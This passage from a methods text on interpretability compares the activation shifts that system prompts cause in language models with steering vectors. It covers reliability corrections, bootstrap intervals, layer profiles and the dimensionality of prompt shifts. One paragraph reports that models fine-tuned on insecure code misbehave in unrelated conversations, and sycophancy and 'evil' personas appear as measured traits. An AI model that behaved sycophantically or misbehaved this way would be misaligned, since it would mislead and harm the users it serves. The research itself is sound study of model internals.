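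None of the 30 role extractions varied the wording of a role's prompt, so any effect specific to that wording is present in both halves of every split and counts as signal. The halves can therefore agree almost perfectly even if vectors from different wordings agree much less. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, found agreement of 0.65 for one set of paraphrased prompts. The format of a prompt can matter even more. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, vectors from prompts with an instruction were already stable with 10 pairs, yet Braun and colleagues found cosines as low as 0.07 between vectors from different prompt formats.

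Whether the wording counts as noise depends on the claim. Li and Ni suggest a rule for evaluations that also applies here: a setting should stay fixed if it is named in the result, and otherwise be treated as one of many possible settings and averaged over. A developer who wants to know what a particular system prompt does can keep its wording fixed, but someone who writes about "sycophancy prompts" has to sample several wordings and put different ones in the two halves.

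The choice changes the corrected cosine. In our example, we got the shift's reliability of 0.90 by splitting the questions under one wording. Suppose a fifth of the shift's squared length is specific to that wording. The reliability for sycophancy prompts in general would then be 0.70, which would lower the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.75 and raise the corrected cosine from 0.53 to 0.60. The 0.53 applies to this prompt, while the 0.60 estimates the average over prompts like it.

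### Intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval for a cosine without any formula. We draw a new sample of questions from the original ones, with replacement, recompute the averages and the cosine, and repeat this a few thousand times. Each time we draw a question, we have to include all its answers and all their tokens. We also have to resample the texts used to compute the steering vector, drawing whole pairs or whole questions.

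Resampling single tokens makes intervals far too narrow, because tokens in the same answer resemble each other. If answers have $m$ tokens and the shifts of two tokens in the same answer have a correlation of $\rho$, the interval is too narrow by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 200 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 4.6. Splitting the tokens into halves, instead of the questions, would inflate the reliability for the same reason.

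*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) resamples whole test items when it compares a targeted change to a model's hidden states with a random change of the same length. The targeted change improved the model's preference for the right answer by 2.14 more than the random one (interval 1.73 to 2.59). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also resample questions for their behavioural results, but for their cosines they resample only the 30 extractions. In Qwen at layer 20, for example, the lawyer's extractions were closer to their own average than to the nearest other role's by 0.358 (interval 0.351 to 0.367). This interval covers only the randomness of the sampled answers, and would probably be wider if it also covered new questions or wordings.

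If the claim is about prompts in general, we also have to resample whole wordings. With only five wordings, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, the resulting interval is rough, and listing the five cosines is more informative.

Bootstrapped cosines are too low on average, because the original average already contains noise and resampling adds more. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, they would centre on about 0.39 instead of 0.45. A simple correction is to move the whole interval up by the difference. If 95% of the resampled cosines lie between 0.33 and 0.45, we would report 0.39 to 0.51.

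To decide whether the agreement is specific to sycophancy, we need an interval for the 0.15 difference in cosine between the sycophancy prompt and the unrelated prompts. Both cosines use the same steering vector and usually the same questions, so they tend to rise and fall together. We should therefore compute the difference within each resample instead of comparing two separate intervals. We should also redraw the unrelated prompts in each resample, because a different set might have averaged 0.25 or 0.35.

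## How agreement changes from layer to layer

The invented sycophancy example has so far used a single layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and a prompt shift may agree with a steering vector at some but not others. To make a layer profile, we repeat the comparison at every layer and plot the results against depth.

### Drawing a layer profile

1. Record the hidden states after every layer, in the same runs and at the same tokens.
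2. At each layer, compute the prompt shift and build a new steering vector from that layer's hidden states. Comparing the vector from layer 16 with the shift at layer 24 would answer a different question, because the layers in between change whatever was added at layer 16.
3. Plot the cosine, the projection and the length of the shift against the same axis of layers.
4. Add each layer's null baseline and reliability ceiling to the plot of cosines.

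One baseline can't serve all layers, because anisotropy can vary a lot with depth, as in Ethayarajh's measurements of GPT-2.

The table extends the invented example to four layers. The numbers for layer 16 are the same as before, and the vector is again a difference in means. The last column shows each cosine after subtracting the cosine of unrelated prompts and dividing by the ceiling. This adjustment assumes that all the prompts' shifts are equally reliable.

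| Layer | Length of shift | Length of vector | Cosine | Projection | Projection / length of vector | Cosine of unrelated prompts | Ceiling | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 20 | 25 | 0.45 | 9.0 | 36% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 40 | 60 | 0.30 | 12.0 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

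The projection is highest at the last layer, the cosine is equally high at layers 16 and 24, and only layer 16 has much agreement that is specific to sycophancy.

Raw projections tend to rise with depth because hidden states get longer. If the shift's length is a fraction $f$ of the hidden state's length, then

$$\text{projection} = \lVert s_\ell\rVert \cos(s_\ell, v_\ell) = f\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert \cos(s_\ell, v_\ell)$$

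If $f$ and the cosine stay constant, the projection grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured a 47% increase in hidden-state length between layers 19 and 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, which would raise a projection by the same percentage without any change in direction. The prompt's influence on the next layer might not have grown, because that layer first rescales its input. Dividing by the gap between the flattering and plain means, as in the sixth column, removes this growth if the gap grows at the same rate.

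Each layer adds to the same running sum, so similar values at neighbouring layers are not independent confirmations. For example, if a shift has length 8 and the next layer adds a perpendicular change of length 3, the old and new shifts still have a cosine of 0.94.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the result

The peak of a layer profile tends to overstate the true cosine at that layer, because picking the highest measured value favours layers where noise raised it. In the invented example, the interval from 0.39 to 0.51 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03. If the true cosine were 0.45 at every layer and the errors were independent, the highest of ten measured cosines would average 0.50. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so 32 layers may amount to only a handful of independent measurements. Even so, an excess of 0.05 would be a third of the 0.15 that is specific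 to sycophancy.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* shows how selection can affect a real study. Its vectors are meant to make models acknowledge hints in a question. The researchers trained a classifier at each layer to predict acknowledgement and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the test questions. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the classifiers at the chosen layers scored 0.61 to 0.70 for single types of hint, with 129 to 143 test questions each.

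The paper calls these scores optimistic. By a rough calculation, with that many questions split about evenly between the two classes, a useless classifier's score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of ten independent useless classifiers would average 0.58. The highest-scoring layers for the four types of hint in Gemma-3 12B were 7, 12, 15 and 41. Across the hints on GPQA, the classifier's score was unrelated to how well steering worked. The paper tested steering with each vector only at that vector's own layer, so differences between hints or datasets can't be separated from differences between layers.

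The remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. Zhu and Zhu set aside 50 examples for this and tried nine evenly spaced layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth. They chose the combination of layer and steering strength that best produced the target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on general tasks. A researcher reporting a cosine can likewise choose the layer using questions that are not used to compute the final prompt shift or steering vector.

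When there isn't enough data for another split, we can find each unrelated prompt's highest cosine with the steering vectors across all layers, and compare the sycophancy prompt's highest cosine with those. The p-value from this comparison accounts for the search over layers.

Using a layer chosen in earlier work also avoids the bias, but that layer may not suit a new trait. Heyman and Vandeputte list the layers where Stolfo and colleagues' steering method worked best for 26 instructions about format or language. These layers ranged from 7 to 27 in Phi-3 Mini and from 9 to 39 in Gemma 2 9B.

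There may be no clear best layer. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate steering vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At 25 of them, the vector raised average accuracy on mathematics problems from 14% to between 35% and 40%. The vectors at the two best layers reached 40.1% and 40.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations.

### Where the prompt acts

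The prompt shift also varies from layer to layer, and we can measure this without a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte measured both accumulated and local shifts for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Layers with almost no local shift alternated with layers that had larger ones. The prompt had its strongest effects on much the same tokens across the layers with larger shifts.

They also found that in 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was the last layer with a large local shift or the layer just after it. The accumulated shift began to level off around that layer, presumably relative to the length of the hidden state, since the shift's absolute length increased in later layers.

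This pattern makes sense because a vector added at one layer can replace the prompt's whole effect only if the prompt contributes little after that layer. The pattern could also let us choose a layer without looking at the cosine we want to report. But counting nine combinations overstates the evidence, because the three traits had very similar profiles within each model. Six of the steering layers came from earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues. They had not tested Llama-3.2-3B, so Heyman and Vandeputte chose layer 16 for that model themselves.

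### How closely steering follows the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte measured the relative error layer by layer in Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model the answers it had written under sycophancy prompts and compared the shift that the prompt caused on these answers with the shift that steering caused on the same text. Some methods steered only at layer 16 and others at every layer.

They also compared constant steering with their own method, which uses one direction per layer but lets the strength depend on each token's hidden state:

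$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ either to make the answers given under the prompt more likely or to reduce the squared distance to the prompted model's hidden states. The second objective makes the steered model resemble the prompted one internally as well as in its output.

Single-layer steering changes nothing before layer 16, so its relative error there is exactly 1. The error rose above 1 at layer 16 but fell below 1 in later layers.

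The error can exceed 1 even when the cosine is positive, and training on squared distance doesn't rule this out. The training loss adds up the errors at layer 16 and all later layers, and the later layers probably contribute most because prompt shifts get longer with depth. The vector with the lowest total error may therefore fit poorly at layer 16. Tokens whose activations the prompt barely shifts may also have raised the average error.

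Heyman and Vandeputte interpret the later fall as a partial return to the model's default behaviour. The two answers they plot token by token support this interpretation, because in both the effect of constant steering had begun to follow the prompt's uneven pattern by layer 26.

The relative error can also fall just because the prompt shift grows. Suppose steering moves the hidden state by 8 and has a cosine of 0.45 with the prompt shift. If the prompt shift also has length 8, the relative error is 1.05. If the prompt shift grows to 20 while steering's effect and the cosine stay the same, the error falls to 0.89. Plotting the cosine between the two shifts at each layer would show whether their directions also become more alike.

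The method that steers at every layer with token-dependent strengths, trained on squared distance, matched the prompt's effect most closely. From layer 10 on, its relative error was clearly lower than the error between prompts that asked for sycophancy in different words. Heyman and Vandeputte find this surprising, and it is the best evidence in their study that one direction per layer can reproduce most of a prompt's internal effect.

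Beating equivalent prompts is easier than it sounds, though, because the steered model gets no prompt and has to learn what the five training wordings have in common. Suppose each wording's shift is a common part plus an independent deviation with squared length $D$. The squared distance between two wordings then averages $2D$, but the squared distance from the common part to any one wording is $D$. If two wordings have a relative error of 0.6, a model that matched only the common part would have an error of about 0.42.

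The training targets were the prompted hidden states, so the method was built to agree with the prompt. A low error on new questions shows that the prompt's effect is regular enough for a simple rule to reproduce, but not that the effect lies along a sycophancy vector from independent material.

Constant vectors at every layer also had low errors when trained to minimize squared distance. Constant steering at one layer therefore seems to fail partly because it has to produce the whole effect at once. When steering is applied at many layers, the model can redistribute the effect among tokens between layers.

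### Different vectors with similar effects

For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that the vectors learned by different all-layer methods had low cosines with each other, even at layers where both methods brought the model close to the same prompted states. Vectors trained for layer 16 alone were more alike, but they were nearly perpendicular to the all-layer vectors for that layer.

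When a method adds a vector at every layer, each vector only has to supply the part of the shift that earlier layers haven't produced. In an invented two-dimensional example, the prompt shift is (10, 0) after layer 9 and (11, 0) after layer 10. One steering method produces a shift of (10, 1) after layer 9, and another produces (10, −1). If layer 10 passes these shifts on unchanged, the first method needs to add (1, −1) and the second (1, 1) to reach (11, 0). These added vectors are perpendicular, although the two methods' shifts have a cosine of 0.98 after layer 9 and are identical after layer 10.

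For this reason, the accumulated prompt shift at layer $\ell$ should be compared with the shift that all the vectors from an all-layer method have together caused by that layer, not directly with a single vector. This combined shift can be measured by running the steered model. To find out what the prompt does within one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte suggest keeping the prompt's effect in every other layer and replacing it in that layer alone.

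They also compared the learned vectors with an ordinary difference in means. The difference in means resembled the vectors from their token-dependent method most when that method was trained on squared distance. This is some evidence that a difference in means captures part of what a prompt does inside the model. But the difference in means was computed from contrasting system prompts, so the two methods had prompts in common.

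### A displacement constructed to match a prompt

Zhu and Zhu report a different layer profile for safety in OLMo 3 7B. They appended a safety instruction to each of 100 inputs and looked for a displacement that would make attention without the instruction give the same output at the first generated token as attention with it. They fitted all the heads of a layer together and compared the resulting displacement with a difference in means, the average hidden state for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones.

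Zhu and Zhu found positive cosines between the displacement and the difference in means at every depth they evaluated. They call this "partial directional alignment" in the appendix, but in the main text they call the directions "highly correlated", which seems too strong. The displacement varies with the prompt, context and input, while the difference in means is one direction for all inputs. They add that a positive cosine doesn't mean the difference in means satisfies the conditions for a match.

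The comparison also lacks a cosine for an unrelated instruction. In the paper's single-head construction, part of the displacement moves an input token's hidden state towards that of a prompt token. If the input is a harmful request and the appended text is harmless, this movement may have a positive cosine with "harmless minus harmful" whatever the text asks for. Appending an instruction to use metric units would test this. Without that test, the profile is weak evidence that the safety instruction itself acts along the safety vector. These cosines also can't be used in place of those of a prompt shift.

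### What later layers do to an added vector

If we steer at layer 16 and want to compare the result with a prompt at layer 24, we have to let the model process the vector first:

1. Run the model on a fixed text without steering.
2. Run it on the same text with $\alpha v_{16}$ added at layer 16.
3. Subtract the hidden states at layer 24. The result is the propagated shift.
4. Compute its cosine with the prompt shift at layer 24.

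The vector should be added at the strength used for steering, because later layers are nonlinear and doubling the vector may more than double the propagated shift.

Sinii and colleagues measured propagated shifts for vectors trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. They compared these shifts with the later layers' own trained vectors, not with prompt shifts. The table shows results for the first-layer (layer 0) vector of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Consistency is the average cosine between a propagated shift and the mean propagated shift. The last column gives the average cosine between a propagated shift and the later layer's own trained vector.

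| Layer | Consistency | Cosine with that layer's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 27 (last) | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Agreement also drops quickly for vectors added at other layers. One layer after a vector is added, the cosine with the next layer's own vector is only 0.17 to 0.68, depending on the layer.

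Two vectors can look almost unrelated in the middle of the model and still push its output in a similar direction. Sinii and colleagues compared the mean shifts at the last layer and found that those from vectors added at any earlier layer had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. Averaging removes much of the variation between tokens, so individual shifts probably agree less.

The vector trained for the last layer was the exception, with an effect that had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the end of each prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy. A low cosine at the last layer can therefore mean that a vector improves the same answers in a different way.

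Direction matters at a given layer. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors for layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well. If any direction had worked equally well, we couldn't use a low cosine to judge how well a vector works.

These results suggest that a steering vector extracted at layer 10 won't match a prompt shift at layer 20, even if both promote the same behaviour. But reinforcement learning can find directions along which prompts don't shift activations, so the numbers themselves may not apply to prompts.

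### Which shapes recur

| Feature of the profile | What recurs | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Local prompt shift | Nearly the same profile for three traits within each model | It dips in early-to-middle layers in the two Llama models, while Qwen2.5-7B shows an oscillating decline |
| Relative error of single-layer steering | Similar trends for three traits in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | The layer where steering begins |
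| Consistency of a propagated shift | It falls at first and is higher again at the last layer, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | For the first layer's vector, the lowest value is 0.31 at layer 25 in Qwen, but 0.24 at layer 11 in Llama, followed by a gradual recovery |
| Cosine between a difference in means and a displacement that matches a prompt | Positive at all evaluated depths in OLMo 3 7B | Tested only for safety |

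The first two rows rest only on Heyman and Vandeputte, the third on Sinii and colleagues, and the last on Zhu and Zhu. None of the three studies plots the cosine between a prompt shift and a separately extracted steering vector at every layer, with a baseline and a ceiling. For a new trait, another trait's prompt-shift profile in the same model is a reasonable guide to which layers to examine first, but a profile from a different model is a much poorer one.

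## How many dimensions a prompt shift occupies

A steering vector moves hidden states along one line. If a prompt's shifts spread over several directions, no single vector can match them all, even at the best layer and with the best strength for each token.

The number of dimensions can be measured for a single prompt or across a collection of prompts. A single prompt's shifts on different questions and tokens may lie along one direction or spread over several. Across a collection, the prompts' mean shifts may differ from each other in a few ways or in many. These two measurements are independent. For example, 20 prompts could each shift every token along one fixed direction, with all 20 directions perpendicular. Each prompt would then occupy one dimension, and the collection would occupy 20. Alternatively, the prompts could all have the same mean shift, while each prompt's shifts vary widely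 from question to question.

Whether a vector can replace a prompt depends on the spread of the shifts that prompt causes. The spread among different prompts' shifts matters for describing hundreds of prompts with a handful of vectors.

### Singular values, with and without the mean

To measure either kind of spread, we stack the shifts as the rows of a matrix $S$. For a single prompt, each row is the shift at one token, or the average over one answer. For a collection, each row is the mean shift of one prompt. The singular value decomposition then writes the matrix as

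$$S = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^{\top}$$

The $b_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of hidden states, and $a_k$ gives the relative amount of direction $k$ in each row. The singular values $\sigma_k$ come in decreasing order, and their squares add up to the total squared length of the shifts. (*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) divides this total by that of the original hidden states to measure how far a change of prompt moves them.) Direction $k$ therefore accounts for the share

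$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The largest share, $p_1$, determines how well a single direction can approximate the prompt's shifts. If we add $b_1$ at every token, with the best strength for each token, the relative error over all tokens is $\sqrt{1-p_1}$, the lowest possible with a single direction. With $p_1 = 0.70$, the error is 0.55.

Standard programs for principal component analysis subtract the mean row first, which can completely change the first principal component. Suppose a prompt causes the shifts (10, 1) and (10, −1). Both lie almost exactly along (1, 0), and a constant steering vector would match them well. Subtracting their mean leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component is perpendicular to the direction we should steer in.

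The mean accounts for this share of the total squared length:

$$\frac{\lVert \bar s\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert s_i\rVert^2}$$

A constant vector can't account for more than that share. In the invented sycophancy example, the share is 25% if the individual shifts are twice as long as their mean.

We should keep the mean shift when testing whether a vector can replace a prompt, and subtract it when asking how the prompt's effect varies with the input. For a collection of prompts, the mean is the component their shifts share. This component was large for the six occupational roles, so it is best to report the spectrum both with and without the mean.

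### Three counts from one spectrum

Several measures turn the shares into a single number. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

and for a matrix with its mean removed it equals the effective dimension used for the matched-covariance baseline. The entropy-based effective rank is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Both measures give 1 if all shifts lie along one direction and $m$ if they spread equally over $m$ directions. A third measure is the number of components needed to account for a fixed share of the shifts' squared length, often 90%.

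This example uses an invented spectrum with shares of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, followed by fifteen shares of 0.01. The last column assumes that the first component is the mean shift.

| Measure | Whole spectrum | Without the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| Components for 90% | 8 | 14 |

The measures differ because they give different weight to the fifteen small components. Those components add almost nothing to the sum of squares in the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that entropy is more sensitive to small components like these. The count of components depends heavily on its threshold, since one component is enough to reach 70% of the total here, but reaching 90% takes eight.

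Papers also use the name "effective rank" for different measures. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses an older definition by Roy and Vetterli, which computes the entropy from the singular values instead of their squares. This gives small components more weight, so our spectrum would have an effective rank of 12.8 instead of 3.7. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), "effective rank" means the participation ratio, which would be 2.0 for our spectrum. A reported effective rank is therefore of little use without its formula.

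### What distorts the count

The number of rows limits the result. Twenty prompts can't span more than 20 dimensions, or 19 after we subtract their mean. The participation ratio falls short well before it reaches this limit. If the true value is $D$ and we sample $N$ prompts at random, with shifts of similar length, we can expect about

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{1}{D}}$$

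With $D$ = 40, this gives 14 for 20 prompts, 29 for 100 and 38 for 1,000. A small $D$ is much easier to estimate; with $D$ = 2, even 20 prompts give 1.9.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the apparent number of dimensions. Suppose 100 shifts truly lie along one direction, but noise makes up a fifth of their squared length and spreads evenly over 99 other directions. The participation ratio is then 1.6 and the entropy-based rank is 4.1, but it takes 51 components to account for 90% of the squared length. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor choice unless we know that the noise's share of the squared length is well below the share the threshold leaves out.

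Near-duplicate prompts lower the participation ratio. Ten prompts with perpendicular shifts of equal length have a ratio of 10 if we don't subtract the mean. If we add nine paraphrases of one of them, each with the same shift as the original, the ratio drops to 3.3, although the shifts still span ten dimensions. A single prompt with a very long shift also lowers the ratio, but we can prevent this by rescaling every shift to length 1.

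Formatting differences can also dominate the spectrum. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compared base models given plain text with their instruction-tuned versions given text in a chat template, and found that the template dominated the estimate of effective rank. The same problem can affect prompt shifts if the layout differs between the two runs.

### A permutation test and a held-out test

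To find out how many directions of difference among prompts are real, we can shuffle the prompts' labels:

1. Measure every prompt's shift on the same questions.
2. Average the shifts by prompt, subtract the overall mean and compute the singular values.
3. Within each question, shuffle the shifts among the prompts, then repeat step 2. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Accept the first component if its singular value is higher than 95% of the shuffled first values. Continue with the second, and stop at the first one that fails.

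The shuffled data show what we would see if all the prompts had the same effect, with the real noise still concentrated in certain directions. The test is conservative for later components, because real differences between the prompts remain in the shuffled data and enlarge its singular values.

A permutation test has to repeat every step that used the labels. Qin and colleagues built their axis of social scale from the levels they had assigned to 75 roles, and the roles' projections followed those levels closely. But when they rebuilt the axis for each shuffle of the levels, the rank correlation was not significant. With 75 vectors in thousands of dimensions, an axis built from shuffled levels can also put the roles in the shuffled order. Permutation tests did support the match between their axis and the first principal component, which doesn't depend on the levels.

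The other test uses new questions. We compute the prompts' mean shifts on one half of the questions, giving a matrix $A$, and on the other half, giving $B$. We then keep only the first $k$ components of $A$ and measure how well they reconstruct $B$:

$$\frac{\lVert B - A_k\rVert^2}{\lVert B\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up all squared entries. Adding a component lowers this error if more of it is signal than noise, and otherwise raises it. The $k$ with the lowest error is therefore the number of components worth keeping with this much data, and more data may reveal more.

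For a single prompt, the rows are tokens or answers, so the two halves share no rows. Instead, we learn the directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ on some questions and compute how much of the squared length of the shifts on other questions lies along them. With $k = 1$, this is the most generous test of a single direction, because it uses the best strength for each token.

### One direction with a strength for each token

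Heyman and Vandeputte tested a version of this idea with their token-dependent steering method, which has one direction per layer. They trained it either to imitate the prompted hidden states or only to make the prompted answers more likely.

Imitation works well for personas. The table gives a judge's average score, from 0 to 100, for the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte set each method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The methods in the table learned by imitation, except for the difference in means.

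| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Token-dependent strength at one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength at every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent strength at every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The best results come from steering at every layer, but they don't show that the accumulated shift has rank one. After 16 layers, the model has received vectors in up to 16 different directions, and later layers have transformed the vectors added earlier. Steering at a single layer comes closer to testing one direction. It does much better than a difference in means but much worse than the prompt, and its relative error at the steered layer was above 1 in Llama-3.2-3B.

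Format instructions are harder. Heyman and Vandeputte used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as writing in capital letters or putting the answer in quotation marks. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction. All results use token-dependent strengths.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
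| One layer, trained to imitate | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| One layer, trained on outputs | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Every layer, trained to imitate | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| Every layer, trained on outputs | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

For several types of instruction, the imitation error barely fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer can't capture the effect of those prompts.

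Variation between prompts, rather than within a single prompt, also explains part of the failure. Five of the twelve types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, and one direction had to represent both "two sections" and "three sections". Without these five types, imitation at every layer falls short of the prompt by 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 6 to 24 points for all twelve.

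A method might also imitate the prompt badly because its strengths are wrong, even if its direction is right. It computes each token's strength as a simple function of the token's hidden state, which might not predict how far the prompt moves that token. Measuring the share $p_1$ on held-out questions would separate the two explanations, since $p_1$ is computed with the ideal strength for each token.

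Training on outputs raised the single-layer success rate from 29.3% to 62.8% in Phi-3 Mini, using the same kind of intervention. This is not evidence that the prompt shift has rank one, because training on outputs can find any direction that leads to the right words, whether or not the prompt uses it. Suppose a model's answer depends only on the first entry of its hidden state, and a prompt causes the shifts (1, 5) and (1, −5). Adding (1, 0) to both hidden states produces exactly the prompted answers, but it accounts for only 4% of the shifts' squared length and leaves a relative error of 0.98.

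Which training goal works better also does not reliably indicate the rank. On AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each model, the single-layer method scored higher when trained on outputs in Gemma 2 2B (0.618 against 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 2), but higher when trained by imitation in Gemma 2 9B (0.900 against 0.667).

### Spread over the tokens of a question

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 questions with each of 20 system prompts and compared the hidden states with those from runs without a system prompt. In the 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they computed Roy and Vetterli's effective rank for the change across tokens. They also counted the layers where a prompt noticeably altered the pattern of similarities among tokens.

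Prompts that altered more layers tended to cause changes of lower effective rank (correlations between −0.59 and −0.79, depending on the model). But these prompts also caused larger changes, and once Usama and Chang controlled for size, rank had no significant relation to the number of altered layers. One possible reason is that the models ran in bfloat16, so rounding noise could make up much of a small change, and this definition of rank is especially sensitive to noise.

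Usama and Chang subtracted the mean over tokens before all of these calculations, so their results exclude any shift shared by all tokens. Safety instructions altered only 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 50.3% for persona prompts. A classifier could still tell from the change in hidden states which category of prompt the model had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang infer that the model registers a safety instruction without acting on it deeply. But a prompt that added the same vector to every token would alter 0% of layers by this measure, even if the vector were long. Either a nearly constant shift or a small one would produce both the low percentage of altered layers and the high classifier accuracy. The size of the mean shift would help distinguish these two explanations.

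### Principal components of role vectors

*The Assistant Axis* is the largest study of how prompted roles differ. A language model wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and each model studied answered 240 questions under every prompt. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the hidden states separately for fully and partly role-played answers, so a role could produce two vectors. They then subtracted the mean of all the vectors and computed principal components at a middle layer.

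| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | Components for 70%, trait vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The last column is for the study's 240 trait vectors, described earlier.

The first component for roles measures distance from the models' default assistant character. Characters such as a bard or a ghost are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other. The roles' positions on this component are similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lies almost at the edge of the range on this component but nearer the middle on the other nine that the researchers checked.

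These are small numbers of components for hundreds of vectors, but 70% is a low threshold. Rebuilding the role vectors from that many components would leave a relative error of 0.55, even with the mean supplied exactly. The first component may also be stronger because some roles contributed two vectors, one full and one partial. Gemma has 448 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 173 roles must have contributed both. The full and partial versions differ in whether the model still describes itself as an AI, which is close to what the first component measures. Llama has the fewest roles with two vectors and needs the most components, although the models differ in other ways too.

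The vectors also come from answers that the models wrote in character, so they include the effect of different words. The researchers fed the instruction-tuned Gemma's answers to its base version, and the first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. They suggest that the base model may already organise characters in this way, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that both versions read the same texts, which differed greatly between characters.

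The meaning of the first component depends on which roles are included. For the 75 roles Qin and colleagues used, it is social scale. Their axis for scale had a cosine of at least 0.96 with the first component in all four models they tested, but only 0.23 with the assistant axis in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), which used another set of personas, reports a first component that runs from refusal to frustration.

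| Model | Share of the first component | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 8.6 |

Qin and colleagues' roles spread over more dimensions in the larger model of each family. Correcting for the limited number of roles with the sampling formula would raise the highest value only from 8.6 to about 9.5. As in *The Assistant Axis*, the roles are most spread out in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

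Role prompts in several languages would probably occupy more dimensions than the same roles in English, because the assistant axis varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed this axis in Qwen3-32B for English and 30 other languages. The cosines with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. Repeated runs agreed at 0.97 in the English-sized setting and 0.89 in Swahili, so correcting for noise would raise the Swahili cosine only to about 0.41.

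Fine-tuning can reduce the number of dimensions that prompt shifts occupy. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona prompts and recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token after each of its 94 layers. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on insecure code, which makes models misbehave in unrelated conversations, and one fine-tuned on secure code. The participation ratio was lowest in the model trained on insecure code, most clearly in the final layers. They trained only one model of each kind, so the difference might partly reflect chance in training. Still, the result suggests that a dimension count measured on one version of a model may not hold for another.

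## Comparing subspaces and whole transformations

When a prompt's shifts occupy several dimensions, a single cosine can miss real agreement or describe an average that fits none of the inputs.

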